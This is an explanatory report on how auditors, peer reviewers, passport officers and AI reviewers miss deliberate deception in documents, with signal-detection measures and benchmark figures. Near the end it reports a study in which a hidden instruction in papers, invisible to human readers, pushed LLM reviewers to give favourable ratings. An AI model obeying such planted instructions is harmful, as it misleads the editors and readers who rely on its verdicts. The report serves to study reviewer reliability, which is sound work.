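# How human experts miss deliberate deception in documents and what that predicts for AI reviewers

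## What counts as a missed deception and how misses are measured

In expert review, a qualified reader checks a document before other people rely on it. Financial auditors check company accounts, peer reviewers check research papers, and inspectors check passports, certificates and bank records. All of them sometimes pass documents meant to deceive them. Language models now do some of the same checking, both on human documents and on the output of other models, and it is an open question how far they miss what people miss.

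The auditors' failure to detect fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, is a good example of a human miss. Its chief executive, Russell Wasendorf Sr., admitted in a plea agreement that he stole customers' money from the early 1990s until July 2012 and hid the withdrawals with forged bank statements, the trade newspaper Investment Executive reported. Auditors wrote to the bank to confirm the balances, but in 2006 Wasendorf had opened a post office box in the bank's name and put its address on the forged statements, so the auditors' forms came to him. He returned false confirmations showing "the amount I needed to show", according to the written confession that MPR News quoted in *Prosecutor* (2012). Prosecutors put the theft at more than $215 million, and Wasendorf received a 50-year sentence, as Fox Business reported in *Peregrine Financial Group ex-CEO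 sentenced to 50 years in jail*.

### Deception and honest error

The auditors' letter would probably have caught an honest mistake, such as a balance mistyped by a bookkeeper at Peregrine, because the bank's reply would have shown the right one. It didn't catch Wasendorf's deception because he knew the letter was coming.

*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind a misstatement was intentional. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Similarly, deliberate deception here means false or misleading content that someone places in a document so that a reader will believe it. The IAASB warns auditors that procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud, and that the risk of missing fraud is higher.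 It cites forgery, transactions that managers deliberately leave out of the books, and collusion, which can make false evidence look persuasive.

Suppose, for illustration, that a set of checks covers 80% of the places in a document where a fault could sit. Honest errors fall more or less anywhere, so the checks reach about 80% of them. A deceiver who knows the checks puts the fault in the remaining 20%, so the share of faults reached drops toward zero even though the checks are the same. Most deceivers know less than that, and many are careless, but a catch rate measured on honest mistakes is still a poor guide to the catch rate for deception and will usually be too high.

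A reader with only one document is badly placed to tell a lie from a mistake. *Deception in evidential reasoning* finds that people make substantial errors when reasoning about a single, possibly deceptive source, and that they do better once independent reports confirm or contradict it. Auditors write to the bank to get such an independent report, but Wasendorf's post office box let him supply the bank's reply himself.

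Often nobody can establish intent to deceive, even afterwards. On 1 December 2026 the *American Economic Review* retracted a 2019 paper by Michela Giorcelli on a management training programme in post-war Italy because its editor had lost confidence in the findings, the Daily Bruin reported in *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). The journal had begun investigating in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). In a comment in the journal's December issue, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Cantoni (2026) writes that several images of 1950s documents show features of digital typesetting, and that the letter forms in one match a computer font. Giorcelli had supplied the images in response to the comment, years after publication,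 so the lettering doesn't show what the original referees could have noticed. It also can't show who made an image, or why. Whether the referees who passed the paper missed a deception therefore remains open.

Researchers can't count misses without knowing which documents were deceptive. There are two main ways to establish this. Researchers can plant the deception themselves, which gives them certainty but loses some realism, or they can use real documents and label them using evidence that emerged later. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) used the second method on excerpts from company earnings calls. It counted an excerpt as fraudulent if the company later restated the accounts under discussion and the restatement was linked to fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action suit. Labels like these treat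 a company whose fraud never came to light as sound, so an auditor who detects that fraud is marked wrong.

### What each reviewer certifies

An auditor offers reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The IAASB describes this as a "high, but not absolute" level of assurance. The company's management and board have the main duty to prevent and detect fraud. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) repeats this point but acknowledges that several corporate collapses have increased public scrutiny of auditors. An auditor who suspects that a document is not authentic must investigate further, but the standard does not require any procedure designed specifically to find inauthentic documents. The standard's examples of suspicious signs include unexpected addresses and changes of font. At Peregrine,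 one man made both the false statements and the false confirmations, so the addresses on them matched.

Peer reviewers promise much less. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, starts from the premise that peer review depends largely on trust. COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) make reviewers responsible for commenting on the quality and rigour of the work. Reviewers should find out at the start whether the journal expects them to look at raw data. If they suspect misconduct, they should tell the editor, and not investigate on their own or contact the authors without permission. So a referee usually assumes the authors are acting in good faith and checks whether the conclusions follow from the data as described. Scholars disagree about whether peer review should catch fraud at all.

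Document inspectors, such as border officers checking passports or bank clerks checking payslips, ask the narrower question of whether a document is authentic. A document is authentic if the named source produced it, with the authority to do so, and nobody has improperly altered it since. An authentic document can still contain lies. For example, a genuine letter from an employer may overstate a salary, and an inspector who passes it has judged its authenticity correctly.

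An AI reviewer is a language model asked to judge a document or another model's output. Researchers call it an LLM judge when it returns a score or a verdict, and an agentic judge when it can also use tools to run code, query data or open files before deciding. It has no professional mandate beyond its instructions. An operator who requests a quality score from 1 to 10 has not asked the model to check whether the data exist, so a low rate of fraud detection may reflect the request as much as the model.

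The reviewer's mandate doesn't affect whether a miss is counted. A referee who passes a fabricated paper has missed the deception, even if nobody asked the referee to look for fabrication, because later readers still rely on the paper. The mandate does matter for explaining the miss or comparing a referee's record with an auditor's.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer either flags a document as deceptive or passes it. If the document is deceptive, flagging it is a hit and passing it is a miss. If the document is sound, flagging it is a false alarm and passing it is a correct pass. The hit rate is the share of deceptive documents that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound documents that the reviewer flags. These two rates are enough to describe all four outcomes, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct pass rate is one minus the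 false alarm rate.

The hit rate alone is close to useless as a measure of skill, because a reviewer who flags every document has a hit rate of 100%. Psychologists therefore use signal detection theory, which began in the study of how people perceive faint sounds and lights and is now also applied to lie detection, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Each document raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Deceptive documents raise more on average, but the amounts vary, so plotting them gives two overlapping bell curves, one for sound documents and one for deceptive ones. The reviewer flags any document that raises suspicion above some threshold.

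Two things about the reviewer can therefore differ: how far apart the curves lie, and where the threshold sits. The formulas recover both from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 50% is in the middle, so its z is 0. 84% gives a z of about 1, 16% gives about −1, and 5% gives about −1.64.

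Discriminability, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At zero the reviewer cannot tell deceptive documents from sound ones, and higher values mean better separation. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point where the curves cross. A positive c means reluctance to flag and a negative c means readiness. In Stanislaw and Todorov's own illustration a hit rate of 93% goes with a false alarm rate of 31%, which works out at a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5: good separation, and some eagerness to say yes. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, and some studies ask "is this genuine?" so that "yes" means "pass". Either choice reverses the sign.)

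### Two reviewers who miss equally often

Two reviewers who each read 100 deceptive and 100 sound documents could both miss half of the deceptions, one because they are guessing and the other because they are reluctant to flag anything.

| | Guessing reviewer | Reluctant reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 deceptive) | 50 | 50 |
| Misses | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms (of 100 sound) | 50 | 2 |
| Correct passes | 50 | 98 |
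| d' | 0 | 2.05 |
| c | 0 | 1.03 |

An employer who looked only at misses would think the two equally bad. But if the employer tells both to flag more freely until each catches 85 of the 100 deceptions, the reluctant reviewer raises about 15 false alarms, while the guessing reviewer raises 85 because they simply flag more of everything. The guessing reviewer needs better evidence or better skills, for instance a way to contact the bank without going through the client. The reluctant reviewer already distinguishes deceptive documents from honest ones well, and mostly needs permission to act on a suspicion or a smaller penalty for being wrong.

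The same confusion has occurred in real workplaces. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in the inspectors' threshold, and this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see faults. Radiologists used to puzzle over why colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. They did so partly because they had different thresholds, and the profession responded by having radiologists go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

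There is evidence that auditors are reluctant to judge a company fraudulent. Hobson and colleagues found that highly experienced auditors, working without special instructions, judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones. Under the formula, any reviewer with that pattern has a positive c. The researchers had told the auditors how common fraud was among the companies, so the low base rate of fraud in ordinary practice does not justify the caution in this experiment. Hobson and colleagues attribute the caution to what auditors learn on the job. Voicing a suspicion means extra procedures, strained budgets and friction with the client, and earlier experiments suggest that it can lead to a worse performance evaluation, while finding a fraud brings few rewards.

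That explanation is plausible, but a positive c does not prove it. Suppose 16% of sound documents exceed a reviewer's threshold. The reviewer might catch 84% of crude forgeries, for a d' of 2 and a c of 0, but only 50% of more skilful ones. If the threshold stays the same, the false alarm rate is still 16%, but d' falls to 1 and c rises to 0.5. The rise in c occurs because the better forgeries moved the neutral point from which c is measured, not because the reviewer became more reluctant. It is therefore worth checking whether the false alarm rate also fell before attributing a rise in c to reluctance.

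The measures have other limitations. They assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which a yes-or-no task cannot test. Graded ratings can test this because each cut-off on the scale gives its own pair of hit and false alarm rates, and an LLM judge that returns a score already supplies such ratings. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of documents tested, so no false alarms in 100 sound documents becomes a rate of 0.5%. A reviewer who passes every document gets a d' of 0 by convention, though they may have noticed many problems and not reported them.

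### What a shared blind spot would be

Equal miss rates don't show whether a human expert and an AI reviewer miss the same documents for the same reason. If each misses 40% of a set of deceptive documents, the documents they miss could be the same or almost entirely different.

A better test is to make a second version of a set of documents that differs in one respect, such as a more prestigious institution on the title page, and give both versions to people and to models. People and a model share a blind spot if the same change moves their verdicts in the same direction. For example, they share one if the change lowers the hit rate from 60% to 45% for people and from 80% to 70% for the model, even though the model catches more in both conditions. If only people's verdicts change, the model does not share the blind spot.

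The prestigious name also needs to be added to the sound documents. If it reduces flags on sound and deceptive documents alike, it has probably made reviewers more reluctant to flag anything. If it reduces flags only on the deceptive ones, it has made deception harder to tell from honesty. Hit rates could fall for both people and models, but for different reasons.

A human referee and a model can make the same mistake through different processes. A referee may go easy on a famous laboratory out of deference or to save time, while a model may have learned a statistical link between famous names and favourable judgments from its training text. Both would then be lenient towards the same papers, so a study of human referees could correctly predict where the model will fail. The study would be a much less reliable guide to fixing the model, because a warning about deference might help the referee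 but leave the statistical link unchanged.

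## How much auditors, peer reviewers, inspectors and AI reviewers catch

Many studies record who discovers fraud in companies, but they don't show what share of frauds auditors catch. Controlled tests of peer reviewers, passport officers and AI reviewers give more reliable detection rates because the researchers knew the right answers. However, most of the faults in the tests that used papers were mistakes rather than deceptions.

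### Who finds fraud in companies

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. External auditors were the first to detect about 2% of them. Tips exposed 43%, internal auditors found 15%, and managers reviewing the work found 13%. Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%, but examining documents first exposed the fraud in only 5%.

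Most of the frauds behind the 2% figure were not the kind that external auditors set out to find. Only about 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. The rest were mostly thefts by staff, and many were small. Auditors only undertake to look for material misstatements, and a typical expenses fraud cost the employer $36,000, which is immaterial in a large company's accounts.

Auditors do better among large companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. A 2007 working-paper version credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 6%. The published article concludes that fraud detection does not rely on the people usually thought responsible for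 it, including auditors.

The 2% and 14% figures are shares of the frauds that somebody found, so they are not detection rates. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a fraud, 400 of the frauds come to light, and auditors are the first to find 40. The auditors' share of detected frauds is 10%, but they caught only 4% of all frauds. If only 100 of the 1,000 frauds were large enough to distort the accounts, and the auditors' 40 were all among them, then auditors caught 40% of the frauds an audit is meant to find, while their published share would still be 10%.

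Timing affects the share too. If an employee reports a fraud in March that the auditors would have found in June, it counts as the employee's detection. A company that opens a better hotline will therefore lower its auditors' share even if they work as before. The share also contains no false alarms, so it can't be converted into a d' or a criterion. Measuring a hit rate requires giving every auditor a case known to be fraudulent, as some experiments with audit partners have done.

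### Errors planted in manuscripts

Since the 1990s, medical journal editors have tested peer reviewers by writing errors into a manuscript, sending it to the journal's usual reviewers, and counting how many of the errors each report mentions.

In a 1998 trial led by Fiona Godlee, a general medical journal took a paper it had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. The journal approached 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which on average commented on two of the eight. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

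For a 1998 experiment, William Baxt and colleagues invented a manuscript about a trial that supposedly showed that the drug propranolol relieves migraine. The manuscript contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and received 203 reviews. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?* (Sullivan, 2024), the reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

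Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a training session and others used a self-taught package, but neither helped much. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, estimates that training helps reviewers find about half an error more out of nine, though the evidence for even that gain is weak.

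A single reviewer finds between a quarter and a third of the serious errors in a doctored paper, but a journal needs only one good reason to reject it. The average reviewer of the migraine paper found only about a third of its serious errors, yet 117 of the 199 who made a recommendation wanted to reject it. The hit rate for the document was therefore 59% if only a recommendation to reject counts as a flag, and 92% if a request for revision also counts.

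The number of errors a reviewer reports can also understate how many the reviewer noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly reviewed a doctored *BMJ* paper and later described this in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had listed three fatal flaws, offered to look more closely if the journal wanted more, and never heard back. Many reviewers probably also stop early when a paper is hopeless. But this would mostly lower the counts of reviewers who recommend rejection, and in Baxt's experiment those reviewers found the most major errors, 39%. The 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%, and they had no obvious reason to hold back a serious objection.

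A more important limitation is that most planted errors are not deceptions. The error that *BMJ* reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which a careful reader can find in the paper's description of its methods. A deceptive author can describe a sound method that nobody followed, and then only the raw data could reveal the deception. The migraine trial was entirely fabricated, but the reviewers were scored on the errors they found in it, not on whether they doubted that the trial had taken place. A quarter to a third is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much deception reviewers catch.

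### Faults that were already there

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the faults authors produce themselves. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using the first submitted versions of 119 real manuscripts reporting clinical trials. Pairs of experienced specialists judged whether each manuscript left out essential information in any of eight areas, such as how the trial assigned patients to groups or what harms it recorded. They also checked whether the authors had reported a different main outcome from the one they had registered. The team then looked up whether the journal's own reviewers had raised each problem.

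Switched outcomes are the closest to deception in this set. Some are innocent, but researchers who dislike the result on their registered outcome can substitute an outcome with a more favorable result, and readers who don't check the register won't know.

For comparison, the team gave each manuscript to a junior researcher who had never reviewed a trial. The juniors had completed a short online course and used a checklist that asked about every area in turn. Because Chauvin and colleagues also report how often each group flagged manuscripts that were sound in the relevant respect, it is possible to work out d' and c:

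| Fault and reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information, journal's reviewers | 20% | 23% | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| Missing information, juniors with checklist | 86% | 39% | 1.36 | −0.40 |
| Switched outcome, journal's reviewers | 11% | 2% | 0.83 | 1.64 |
| Switched outcome, juniors with checklist | 61% | 23% | 1.02 | 0.23 |

The journals' reviewers complained about missing information slightly more often where the specialists judged the reporting adequate than where they judged it inadequate. Their d', which measures how well they told adequate reporting from inadequate, is therefore about zero. The checklist greatly improved d' here, but it also produced many more false alarms.

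For switched outcomes, the result is different. The journals' reviewers rarely mentioned a switch, but they also almost never alleged one that hadn't happened. The juniors caught far more switches, mainly because they were much readier to flag one. Their c was 0.23, compared with 1.64 for the journals' reviewers, while d' was nearly the same. The sample contained few switched outcomes, so these figures are rough. The juniors also had to answer every question on a checklist, while the journals' reviewers wrote whatever they liked, so some of those reviewers may have noticed a gap and not thought it worth mentioning.

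Readers can miss most of the discrepancies in a paper even when told what to look for. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 people a published report of a trial of a stem cell treatment for heart failure. They asked them to examine its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that can't both be true. The report contained 39. Some were simple arithmetic errors, such as a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 that a table gave as a change of −29.3. The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

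Half of the readers were medical students, and those who gave a time had typically spent 20 minutes on the task, so the study didn't test experts at their best. Experience helped only a little, though. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found 11.5% of the discrepancies. Results varied widely, and one reader found 26 of the 39. Many readers also didn't do what Cole and colleagues had asked. Only 30% later described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables, and many said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions.

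*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found discrepancies significantly more often in retracted reports than in unretracted ones. Many unretracted reports also contain them, often for innocent reasons, so a discrepancy justifies a closer look but doesn't prove deception.

### Faces and passports

Passport officers score much better than peer reviewers, at least at matching faces to photographs, the part of their job that researchers have measured most carefully. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that modern passports are difficult to alter, so an impostor may instead use a genuine passport that belongs to someone who looks similar. The officer then has to notice that the person at the counter is not the person in the photograph.

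*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. Students came to the officers' desks and presented a card. The officer saw a photograph on a screen for ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student. About half of the photographs showed somebody else. The officers accepted 14% of these and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. In the terms used for documents, that is a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 6%, which gives a d' of 2.6 and a c of 0.24. The officers distinguished the two kinds of photograph well but were slightly reluctant to flag a mismatch.

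The test was easier than the real job in some ways. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to pick each false photograph from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for a closer match. A later test used pairs of photographs in which one was at least two years old or came from an official document. Officers and students together still caught 89% of the mismatches, but they wrongly rejected 29% of the true matches, many more than in the first test, because people had come to look less like their own photographs.

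Experience made no measurable difference in any of the tests. The officers averaged more than eight years in the job, and nearly all had taken a course in comparing faces, but they scored 79% on a standard face-matching test, compared with 81% for the general population. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they seldom learn whether a decision was right. Individual scores ranged from below 70% to perfect on tasks where guessing gives 50%, so selecting people who are good at matching faces would probably help more than the existing training.

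Software doesn't remove the problem if a person still makes the final decision. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested passport officers whose daily work includes checking lists of possible matches from a face recognition program. The officers did no better than untrained students, who made mistakes on more than half of the lists.

All of these photographs were authentic, and the only question was whose face they showed. Altered payslips and forged bank statements contain quite different clues, so the 86% shouldn't be applied to forged documents.

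### Errors that AI reviewers find

Researchers test AI reviewers much as the *BMJ* tested people. They usually report recall, the share of errors the reviewer catches, and sometimes precision, the share of the reviewer's complaints that are correct.

AI reviewers' recall has risen quickly. On SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of real errors from human-written manuscripts, the best recall originally reported was 21.1%. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a single pass by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 faulty equations and proofs taken from SPOT. Those 29 are the most clear-cut errors in SPOT, so part of the gain may come from the selection. Newer models' training data may also have included discussions of the retracted papers.

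Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ruled out that last possibility by using papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. They took 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and inserted 357 errors in total, ranging from a changed decimal to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. On the astrophysics papers, the share of errors found depended heavily on both the model and the request:

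| Model | One-sentence request for a referee report | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Gemini's recall tripled when the instructions specified what to check, so much of its low score was due to the original instructions rather than an inability to see the errors. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from the extra instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues also built an agentic judge, Skepthical, which runs calculations and retrieves cited papers. It found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Its biggest advantage was on misrepresented citations, where it found 46.7% and no other system found more than 26.7%. It did not have that advantage on the machine learning papers, apparently because the models already knew the cited work. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of all errors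 in those papers without any tools. Two small models trained specifically on peer reviews found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any single system, and a commercial review tool found 30, the fewest. The best system in Nguyen, Hao and colleagues' *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reached a similar rate, 71.6%, across eight subject areas.

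Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the assurance that all measures and exclusions were reported, and no system flagged its absence. This is Litvak's most useful finding for deception, because deceivers also leave things out, such as the unrecorded transactions that the auditing standard warns about, and an omission gives a reviewer no false sentence to object to.

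AI reviewers may also miss errors that reverse a result. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 verified errors. Pixtral-Large found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model found any errors that reversed a trend. The reviewers who didn't notice that the migraine paper's conclusions lacked support made a similar mistake. Stronger models may well do better.

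A model's recall, like a person's hit rate, doesn't account for false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues list eleven earlier systems and benchmarks, including FLAWS, which plants errors in machine learning papers. Only one of the eleven fully tested for false alarms on clean papers. Zubeldia and colleagues ran such a test and report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, with mathematics the main source of false positives. However, other models wrote the errors and judged most of the results, and a human checked the judging on only one paper.

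When researchers make the faults subtle, AI reviewers again face a trade-off between catching them and raising false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models, including several from OpenAI, could tell if a legal citation supports the sentence it follows. The models caught nearly every citation to the wrong case. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong passage, their recall on the hardest examples from court opinions was between 36.5% and 60.6%. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic, and no model combined high recall on these examples with few false alarms.

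A model that finds errors may still give a paper too high a score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared the ratings of 12 models with those of human referees on 898 papers from machine learning conferences, but did not measure how many errors the models found. Most models rated papers higher than the referees did, especially weaker papers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 was about half a point harsher than the referees at two of the three conferences. The study also tested one real deception, an instruction to give a favourable review, hidden in the paper where human readers can't see it. It raised a substantial share of low-scoring papers to a rating that would normally mean acceptance.

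Zubeldia and Litvak both published in November 2026, but they tested models that were available by June, and companies have since released stronger ones. Their scores are the best recent evidence but probably underestimate what the strongest models would now find. Newer models don't always do better on this task, though. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 of the errors in Litvak's test and the older Opus 4.6 found 59, a gap small enough to be chance.

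### Which rates are comparable

| Task | Reviewer | Kind of fault | Rate | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of organisations of all sizes | External auditors | Frauds that came to light | 2% found first | Not applicable | ACFE |
| Audit of large US companies | External auditors | Frauds that came to light | 14% found first | Not applicable | Dyck and colleagues |
| Review of a medical paper | Journal's reviewers | 8 planted weaknesses | 25% | Not measured | Godlee |
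| Review of an invented trial | Journal's reviewers | 10 planted major errors | About 33% | Not measured | Baxt, in Sullivan |
| Review of three medical papers | *BMJ* reviewers | 9 planted major errors in each | 29–33% | Not measured | Schroter and colleagues |
| Review of real trial manuscripts | Journals' reviewers | Missing information | 20% | 23% | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Review of real trial manuscripts | Journals' reviewers | Switched main outcome | 11% | 2% | Chauvin and colleagues |
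| Search for discrepancies in a published trial | Doctors, scientists and students | 39 natural discrepancies | 5% | Not measured | Cole and colleagues |
| Matching a person to a photograph | Passport officers | Photograph of someone else | 86% | 6% | White and colleagues |
| Review of psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 100 planted errors | 71% | Not measured | Litvak |
| Review of astrophysics papers | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 177 planted errors | 61% | Below 10% for most systems | Zubeldia and colleagues |
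| Review of machine learning papers | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 180 planted errors | 81% | Below 10% for most systems | Zubeldia and colleagues |

The auditors' figures are shares of detected frauds, so they cannot be compared with anything else in the table. The passport officers' figures are actual hit and false alarm rates, but the officers were answering a narrow question with the evidence in plain view. The three experiments with planted errors in medical papers used the same method on similar reviewers, so their results can be compared with one another, and they agree fairly well.

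The human referees' 25–33% and GPT-5.5's 71% are not directly comparable. The studies used similar methods but different papers and errors, and neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues gave their papers to human referees. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak deliberately made the final set harder, which may put the models at a disadvantage. But a model that makes 51 comments on a paper has many more chances to hit a planted error than a referee does. The human reviews that Li and colleagues collected averaged only 155 words. GPT-5.5 probably finds more planted errors than a typical referee, but nobody can say how much of the gap would remain if the referee also wrote 51 comments, or if the model had to choose its best five.

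## Expecting honesty when fraud is rare

About half of the photographs in White and colleagues' passport test showed the wrong person, and every paper that Schroter and colleagues sent to reviewers contained errors. Outside such tests, nearly every traveller at a border carries their own passport, and most company accounts contain no material fraud. Reviewers miss more fraud when it is rare, partly because a rational reviewer needs stronger evidence before flagging a rare event and partly because they get few chances to learn what fraud looks like.

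### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 documents, of which 1% are fraudulent. The reviewer's hit rate of 70% and false alarm rate of 28% give a d' of 1.1 and a c of almost zero, so the reviewer is moderately skilled and has almost no bias toward judging documents fraudulent or honest.

| | Fraudulent | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 2,772 | 2,842 |
| Passed | 30 | 7,128 | 7,158 |
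| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 2,842 flags, or about 2.5%, are correct. If half of the documents had been fraudulent, about 71% of the same reviewer's flags would have been correct.

Before anyone reads a document, the odds that it is fraudulent are 1 to 99. This reviewer is 2.5 times as likely to flag a fraudulent document as a sound one (70% divided by 28%), so a flag raises the odds to only 2.5 to 99. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer would have to keep the 70% hit rate and cut the false alarm rate to 0.7%.

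A second check can help only if it is strong. The flagged pile contains about 40 sound documents for every fraud, so to bring a flagged document to even odds, the second check must give a result about 40 times as likely for a fraud as for a sound document. Rereading the document will rarely do that, but writing to the bank at an address the auditor found independently might.

A reviewer who understands these odds will raise the threshold. The rational rule is to flag a document only if the evidence is more likely under fraud than under honesty by at least this factor, where p is the base rate:

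required factor = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of that factor, divided by d'. The next table applies this formula to a reviewer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and has a d' of 2.6, as good as the Sydney passport officers.

| Base rate of fraud | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
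|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 68% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.77 | 32% | 0.1% |

The miss rate rises from 10% to 68%, even though the reviewer is equally skilled in every row. The weaker reviewer, with a d' of 1.1, would do best to pass nearly everything when the base rate is 1%.

However, a missed fraud and a false alarm seldom do equal harm. If a missed fraud does 99 times as much harm, this offsets the rarity of fraud, the best c returns to zero, and the reviewer who wrongly flagged 2,772 documents was behaving sensibly. Whether a high threshold is a mistake therefore depends on whose losses count. Investors lose the most from a missed fraud, while the auditor who raises a false alarm personally bears the consequences.

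### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The best-known early demonstration is Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items are often missed in visual searches* (2005). In these experiments, people look at many images in turn and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues' *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), making targets rarer can alone raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

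In 2014, Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found a strong version of the effect in identity checks. Volunteers judged more than 200 pairs of photographs, comparing recent photographs with student ID photographs taken up to seven years earlier. Volunteers missed about 20% of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed different people, Medical Xpress (2014) reported. They missed 45% when only 10% of the pairs did, Papesh wrote in Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*. (*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* gives slightly higher figures for the same study, 25% and nearly 50%.) Papesh and Goldinger tried asking the volunteers how certain they were and letting them recheck some pairs, but the misses persisted.

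Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so a test on professionals at work is more informative. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the regular workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of scans. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study.

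| Setting | Cancers missed | Normal scans flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The last two columns follow from the published rates. All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. But the settings differed in more than the base rate. Radiologists in the clinic had a normal day's work to get through, and those in the laboratory knew that somebody was testing them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but the comparison can't completely separate the effect of rarity from these other differences.

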